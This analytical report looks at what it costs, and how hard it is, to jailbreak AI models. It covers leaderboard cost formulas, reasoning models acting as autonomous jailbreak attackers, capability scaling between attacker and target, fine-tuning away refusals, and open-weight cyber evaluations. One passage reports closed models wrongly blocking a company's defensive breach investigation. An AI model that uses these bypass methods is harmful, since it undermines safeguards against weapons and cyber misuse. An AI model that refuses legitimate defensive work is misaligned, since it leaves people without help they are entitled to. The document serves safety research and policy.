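The simplest way to estimate the cost of a jailbreak is to divide what the team spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. On Grok 4.5, random search tried 1,000 attacks, of which 63 succeeded, or about one in 16. FAR.AI puts the average cost per success at $58, which comes to about $3.65 per attack and $3,650 for the whole search. On Gemini, each success took an average of 56 attacks and $278.

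An appendix to the study gives a more elaborate estimate, for an attacker who wants only one universal jailbreak. He tests each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. He stops when one of them reaches 75%. His expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × D

Here c is the price of one request and s is the share of candidates that pass the first test. V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V ÷ W corresponds to the 16 above. D corrects for candidates that resemble each other. If 10% pass the first test, the attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per candidate instead of 103.

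To calculate D, the team measures how far two candidates u and v overlap:

ρ(u, v) = techniques in both ÷ techniques in either

Techniques that every candidate shares don't count. If w is each candidate's chance of passing both tests, then

D = Σ w(u) × w(v) × ρ(u, v) ÷ Σ w(v)²

where the upper sum runs over all pairs, including each candidate with itself. Suppose three candidates are certain to pass and the rest certain to fail. If two of the three have an overlap of 0.5 and the third shares nothing with them, the upper sum is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 and the lower one is 3, so D is 1.33 and the cost rises by a third. If all three were identical, D would be 3.

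This correction doesn't suit the attacker in the formula, who tries candidates in random order. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker will need about 16 tries on average, whether the 63 are all alike or all different. Similarity matters more to the company, because one fix might stop all 63 if they are alike. On a downloaded model, which nobody can fix, the correction would overstate the price.

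The table gives the estimated cost with the first test and without it.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini in all four domains by either method, and this order held when the team varied the formula's settings. The dollar amounts are much less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok, using the simple average, while the appendix gives $206 or $954. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average but its most expensive by the other two methods.

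Much of the difference is the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works. A tester needs the 103 requests to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. When the team raised the bar for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90%, the estimated cost fell, even though a higher bar is harder to meet, because high success rates take fewer requests to confirm. By the study's formula, the attacker needs 142 requests for a 60% bar but only 25 for a 90% one. A real attacker with five questions could skip this confirmation and try each candidate jailbreak on those five.

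The estimate also leaves out labour, the judge's fees, toolkit development and the risk of the company closing the attacker's account. FAR.AI says the figures assume the attacker has their own tools, and that they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

### When the search finds nothing

With no successes, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. The team then sets W to 3, because the chance of seeing no successes when three are expected is about 5%. This gives a lower limit on the cost, which FAR.AI reports as more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

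This figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. The limit should depend on each model's price per request, and it should be lower for an attacker who screens candidates first. Yet the study gives $14,200 for all four models wherever it found no successes, with or without screening. Biology on Grok is one example. The whole random search on Grok cost about $3,650, so the biology part probably cost at most about $730. If that spending produced no successes, the 95% lower limit is about a third of $730, or $240. The study doesn't explain the difference.

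Comparing success rates is more reliable than comparing prices. If none of 1,000 random attacks worked on Claude or GPT, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Random search therefore succeeds at least 21 times as often on Grok and 6 times as often on Gemini. By the same reasoning, the expert's rate on Claude and GPT is below 0.6%, and the rate on Grok is at least 128 times as high. The expert's attacks thus support the claim of a more than hundredfold gap better than the dollar figures do.

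It is less clear how much of this gap would remain if the weights were public. Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any attack. Anthropic's service blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 generated anything, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would have responded on its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's service blocked at least 80% of the biology and cyber requests but at most 20% of the others. Something other than this blocking must have protected GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry and explosives, perhaps the model's own refusals or a check on its answers.

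Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and biology is the only domain in which all four services blocked most of the direct requests. The judge may have contributed to this result, since it missed a third of true successes in biology. An attack that always worked would average only 67% and usually fall below the threshold for a universal jailbreak, though ten expert attacks passed that threshold on the earlier Grok 4.3. To the extent that the services' filters explain the result, a downloaded copy of the model would lose that protection.

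### Reasoning models as attackers

Adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out, used to need a person who could read a refusal and think of another approach, but reasoning models can now do some of that work. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers: the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini.

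Each attacker received a harmful aim and general instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets without further human help. The 70 aims covered seven categories, including cybercrime and self-harm. Three models scored every response from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed help that a layperson could follow. Their average scores closely matched the researchers' own on 100 responses.

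The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14% (68 of 70 aims). An aim counted as a success if any attacker got a 5 from any target at any point. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each aim had 360 chances. The figure therefore shows how often at least one model would help, not how likely a given attacker is to break a given model. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most 5s, only 7.89% of responses scored 5.

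The rates for single targets are more useful, though they still combine all four attackers.

| Target | Aims that reached a 5 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The open-weight models are spread across most of this range, so open weights alone don't explain how well a model resisted conversational attacks. The targets had only the protections their developers or hosts supplied.

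The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a score of 5 from at least one target on 90% of the aims, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, or stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had an answer, while Grok kept asking for more detail.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control tests. When they sent the aims directly to the targets, even the weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave responses that scored a 5 for only 3 of the 70. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason, as the attacker on a random subset, only 4 of 900 responses scored a 5. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a good attacker. The second test supports this only in part, because they gave V3 the same instructions they had tuned for reasoning models. Qwen3 235B can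 reason and still did badly as an attacker.

They also tested a safety reminder that the host adds to every incoming message as a defence. With the reminder in place, R1 as the attacker and ten of the aims, only five of 900 messages led to a score of 5. However, anyone who runs a local copy can leave the reminder out.

### The gap between attacker and target

When one model attacks another, a stronger attacker should succeed more often and a stronger target should be harder to break. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Their 22 attackers came from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. All had open weights, because the researchers first had to fine-tune them to stop refusing. The 29 targets also included closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

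The researchers tested each attacker-target pair with four kinds of automated attack on 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25 attempts per request, and recorded the success rate of the best attack. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro score. An attacker's average success rate across targets rose almost linearly with its score. As target capability increased, the highest success rate against a target fell slowly until the target was about as capable as the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%, and fell quickly after that.

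To compare scores, they converted each to log-odds, defined as

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and took the gap between attacker and target:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The typical relation across the targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the two models are equally capable, the gap is zero and the equation predicts a success rate of 31%.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
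|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 85% | 62% | 80% |

The last case matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can update a downloaded copy as attackers improve. If the equation holds, a model that resists most attacks from equally capable attackers today will fail against a much better attacker in a year or two. That attacker may itself be an open-weight model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that capable attackers soon become available to anyone, although cyber tasks test a different skill from persuasion.

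The equation does not fit the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which were much more robust than their scores predicted. The researchers left them out of the typical curve. They suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Panfilov and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training can protect a model even from far stronger attackers. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

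A model's score on a general knowledge test is also a crude measure of how well it attacks. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro than with those on the science and mathematics parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight. This is plausible, but capable models score well on almost everything, so we can't tell from the correlations which ability matters.

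Cisco's conversation test fits the curve less well, because Chang and colleagues got high success rates with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker weaker than most of its targets. Judging errors may have inflated the rates. The prepared conversation strategies may also have made up for the weak attacker, which would mean that success depends on more than the attacker's general capability.

Panfilov and colleagues extend their curve to human red-teamers, whom they treat as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. On that assumption, people would succeed on about 30% of requests against a model that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. I doubt that human attackers have a fixed score as a model does, because people learn from one attack to the next, share what they find, and may use models as tools. The forecast also gets little support from Gray Swan's competition with UK AISI, where capability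 and robustness were weakly linked.

### Whether automation removes the need for skill

In all of these studies, people had already built expertise into the tool. FAR.AI's program chose attacks at random, but from techniques that experienced red-teamers had collected, adapted and fitted together. Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers methods that earlier researchers had designed, along with worked examples.

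The clearest evidence comes from Hagendorff and colleagues, who claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. But the attacker didn't appear able to succeed when given only a short order to jailbreak the target. The instructions that worked included advice on conversation, refusals and persuasion, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing. The attackers mostly used the persuasive strategies these instructions suggested. The study didn't test novices or report what the attacks cost.

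Automation has moved much of the skill into tools, so the skill an attacker needs depends on which tools they can get. Hagendorff and colleagues share their instructions only on request, for research and safety testing. FAR.AI left details of the successful jailbreaks out of its public report. Panfilov and colleagues published their code. Someone using a good public tool must be able to install software and pay for model access, but doesn't need to know how to persuade a model.

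Expertise still helps someone who has the tool, but how much depends on the target model. On Grok 4.5, the expert needed about 1.3 attacks per universal jailbreak and the program needed 16. At $3.65 per attack, the expert would have saved about $53, an extra expense that would deter almost no one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $5 per attack, the saving would have been about $267. Neither the expert nor the program found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from this test how much expertise helps against those models. Expertise probably matters most against strong safeguards, because breaking them may take a new technique or an adaptive attack, and the leaderboard allowed neither.

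These savings are rough, since attacks that pass the early stages cost more to test, but they suggest that how many people can jailbreak a weakly protected model depends mainly on access to tools and a small budget. Human skill could still limit attacks on a well-protected model.

### What a price for an open-weight model would have to include

The simplest way to extend the leaderboard would be to run its attacks on downloaded weights without filters. The first stage, screening, would try 1,000 attacks on 40 requests each, producing 40,000 responses. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, this would cost at most about $490 if responses were capped at 4,096 tokens, or $3,600 if they were capped at 30,000 to allow for long reasoning traces. If the model were as vulnerable as Grok 4.5, screening with the shorter limit would cost about $8 per universal jailbreak.

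Open-weight models also tend to cost less to run than the closed models on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI found they cost a fraction as much in its cyber tests. A lower dollar figure could therefore reflect cheaper tokens rather than weaker safeguards, so a report should give the number of requests as well as the price.

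Such a test would still measure the cost of only one method of attack. An attacker with the weights can also use prefill or download an already altered copy, and will presumably choose whichever is cheapest. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an almost complete absence of guardrails on altered open-weight models in a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism. If a good altered copy of a model exists, the attacker pays nothing to find a bypass, however well the original resists prompts. The cost of a prompt jailbreak would then correctly measure the original model's safeguard but greatly overstate what the attacker has to pay.

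The price should also distinguish the first attacker from everyone who comes later:

cost per user = (cost of finding the bypass ÷ number of users) + cost of applying it + cost of running the model

If a search costs $14,200 and 1,000 people use the result, it costs $14.20 per user. That is about the price of 15 minutes on the two rented servers that Kimi K3 would need, so each user of a model that size would soon spend more on running it than on their share of the search.

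Nobody can block a bypass on a downloaded model, so the number of people using the bypass can keep growing. A hosted model and a downloadable one would therefore offer very different protection even if finding a bypass cost $14,200 for each.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system that separates some of these costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy, each from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that is expensive to find but that anyone can paste would get a low score for discovery and a high one for deployment. Separate scores are useful for an open-weight model because publishing a jailbreak can eliminate the cost of discovering it without changing the cost of running the model.

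Labour is the hardest cost to include. FAR.AI's testers needed about 45 minutes to develop one of their new attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes to $75 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. Random search cost $58 on Grok 4.5, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models. To find out whether a person or a program breaks an open-weight model more cheaply, testers would have to give both the same weights and requests, and count the hours spent building the program.

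## What a bypassed model can do for an attacker

A 99% attack success rate shows that a model will write answers that look harmful to a judge. Those answers may still be wrong, or leave out the step that matters. They may repeat what the attacker could have found with a search engine. Even an attacker with a perfect answer may lack the materials, equipment or practice to use it. The harm that a model adds is

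added risk = chance that the crime succeeds with the model − chance that it succeeds without it

If a group has a 2% chance of carrying out a plan with a search engine and a 3% chance with a jailbroken model, the model adds one percentage point of risk. No judge could work out that difference from the model's output. A low jailbreak success rate also doesn't guarantee that the added risk is small, because a model may answer harmful requests as ordinary ones, without a jailbreak.

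### Cyber tasks that needed no jailbreak

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or to attack a network.

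The first test, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and records how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The second, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

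| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to running any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten runs. The true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%, but one success shows that the model can do it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way into the network. Real networks would be harder to attack because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately included.

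The institutes switched off the closed US models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities, and a member of the public may get less hacking help from a more capable closed model than from Kimi K3.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

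This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused to build exploits, since benchmark tasks usually don't state a malicious purpose.

### What skill is left

For tasks like these, red-teamers spend no time or money on a bypass. An attacker still has to choose a target, get a foothold in its network, set up an agent with suitable tools, and notice when the agent has gone wrong. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes supplied the foothold and the working environment, so the test doesn't show that a beginner could have carried out the same attack.

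Each run of an attack could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $300 at an assumed $3 per million. If one run in ten succeeds, a completed attack would cost up to $3,000 on average, while 20 hours of a human expert's time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $2,000. The model may not save the attacker money, but it removes the need to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

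In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of multi-step attack scenarios and none of a set of open-ended research tasks. In the attack scenarios, it often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in but then failed to complete the attack. Irregular judges its overall hacking ability to be close to that of three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but finds it less reliable.

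These limits may not last long. CAISI (2026) likewise rates GLM-5.2's cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. UK AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If that lag holds, open-weight models would reach the capabilities in the right-hand column of the table between late 2026 and early 2027.

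The Decoder suggests one reason the lag might be longer for hacking than for other skills. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn from. This explanation is speculative and rests on an allegation, but it would fit a model that does well on general tests and worse on exploits.

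### How much ability a jailbreak costs

Some requests do need a jailbreak, and the jailbreak itself can make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Grading instructions for a weapon takes an expert, and there is often no unrestricted copy of the model to compare with. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. They defined

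jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt had a tax of up to 91%, which would leave about 8% right. Fine-tuning the refusals away cost almost nothing, and neither did filling the prompt with examples of compliance.

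Across the eight attacks, the success rate had no clear relation to how much accuracy the model lost. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put a less useful attack first. Suppose one attack always gets an answer but reduces accuracy to 8%, while another gets an answer only a fifth of the time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Out of 100 of these problems, the first yields about 8 correct answers and the second about 19. The first attack is even worse for novices who can't tell which answers are correct, because 92 of its 100 answers would mislead them.

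Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy when the researchers relied on a model's own safety training. They reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to solve most of them. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models kept no more of their accuracy when jailbroken than smaller ones did. But a year later, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the request into a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. A more capable model can decode the cipher, but it can't recover a detail that a rewriting attack has dropped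 from the question.

Anthropic's researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Their evidence is strongest for answering questions, because all five main tests were multiple-choice. Small errors have more chances to spoil the result in a long task, and in a preliminary experiment on an agent task, some jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests by 40% on average.

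An attacker with an open-weight model can choose a method that does little to reduce the model's ability. CAISI's best public jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but fine-tuning avoids that problem. A tailored prefill lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a mathematics test by under five points, and FAR.AI reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability. But a model that keeps its ability can still give harmful answers that are incorrect, and nobody has shown that the weapons information Mindgard obtained from Kimi would work.

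### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They simulated that attacker by training a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own methods.

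Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string.

The biology training improved the model's performance considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. In external tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

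The cyber training achieved very little. The original model had never refused a cyber task, so the training had no refusals to remove. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early.

OpenAI's threshold of concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below it, and the company released gpt-oss.

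The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they had little specialist data and gave gpt-oss only simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further with it. OpenAI was also evaluating a model it wanted to release. Even so, the method suits an open-weight model because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

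Less than a year after every model in OpenAI's test failed to complete a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed one. The networks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but developers can no longer assume that open-weight models always fail at such attacks. Wallace and colleagues also point out that comparing each release with existing models can miss a rise in total danger, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. They warn that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

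In August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model in that time and that Z.ai then released it under a permissive licence. The delay gave some defenders a head start, but any refusals Z.ai added during it are as easy to remove as the earlier ones.

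### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, an attacker with a correct answer still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

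The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The trial measured what happens after a novice has a model's help. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so it didn't test jailbreaks or show how hard they are. It also used closed models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what a current open-weight model could add.

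The trial's results don't rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pools the tasks. It estimates that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

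A real attacker would face further obstacles, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

Novices gain much more from models when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology questions and programming tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Both studies used models of about the same age, so newer models can't explain the difference. It probably comes from the tasks, which suggests that good answers are much less useful in physical laboratory work.

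In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. This is another sign that people can get sensitive help without a jailbreak. It doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed, because few of the research questions participants were answering would look malicious. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

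### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

Filtering the training data is a safeguard that doesn't depend on refusal, because even a compliant model has learned less that could help an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, and in one version a classifier then chose which of the flagged documents to remove from the last phase of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

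The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with search.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that ten thousand training steps take about ten hours on an H200 processor and cost $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the training text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Much of the text was public before the developer filtered it out, so an attacker could collect it again, but a novice would find that hard.

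Their own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting such proteins, then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. Restoring the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79. This took three to six times as much computing as restoring a model about a fifth of its size, so the computing needed to undo filtering may rise roughly in proportion to model size.

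In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a newer method that alternates normal training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. An attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If the same ratio applied to the $50 estimate, the price would be about $1,000, which would put off a casual user but not an organised group.

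### Moonshot's filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an internal Moonshot test from 90.5% to 81.0%, doubling its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot has not published the test. It might contain many easy tasks that both versions solve, in which case the loss on hard tasks would be larger than the average loss. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company admits the model can still find security flaws, but says it is worse at this than other advanced models.

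The filter also came late in training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber material from the mid-training data and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. *Deep Ignorance* describes models trained on filtered data from the start. If Kimi's first and longest phase of training included material on software flaws, the model may still have that knowledge and lack only practice in using it.

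Nobody has published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability, but studies of smaller models suggest that it could. If the cost rises in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than the biggest protein model would cost tens of thousands of dollars, though extrapolating that far, and from proteins to hacking, is little more than a guess. OpenAI's poor results from cyber training on gpt-oss suggest that gains can be hard to get, but gpt-oss had no comparable gap to fill. An outside group with the weights could find out by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on public hacking exercises and reporting how many of the 9.5 points return and what the training cost.

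An attacker might not bother to get around the filtering. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and Kimi K3 could already complete a simulated attack. Filtering may therefore have slowed the growth of hacking ability in open-weight models without reducing what is available to download. This is close to Moonshot's stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

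### The dispute over open release

Evaluators argue against releasing dangerous models because the risk is permanent. UK AISI, quoted by The Decoder, warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

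More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that open weights make advanced AI available to more people, let outsiders find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

Hugging Face's experience that month supports the last point. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Refusals that stop attackers can also stop defenders, sometimes while they are responding to a breach.

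This is a strong argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable cyber models, which would help a hospital's security contractor without helping a ransomware gang. But the company decides who qualifies, and a victim who hasn't registered before an attack may have to wait. How much these drawbacks matter depends on how quickly vetting works.

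The argument from transparency is also partly right. FAR.AI could send 50 models thousands of prefilled requests, and *TamperBench* could alter 21 of them, only because the weights were public. But finding a flaw in a released model doesn't fix the copies people already have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was "at least as likely". Both camps have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the processors that open-weight models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

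The argument that wider access to models helps defenders is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A company that uses a model to find a flaw in its software can fix the flaw before an attacker exploits it. A hospital has no comparable way to protect its patients from a new pathogen, so wider access helps it less. A single rule for all open-weight models would ignore this difference.

Papadatos objects to releasing dangerous capabilities, and the companies object to a ban on open weights, so both could accept the release of a model that adds little to what attackers already have. They would still have to agree on who decides whether a model meets that standard. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but not, so far, open ones, and that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. For now, the developer that wants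 to release the weights usually decides.
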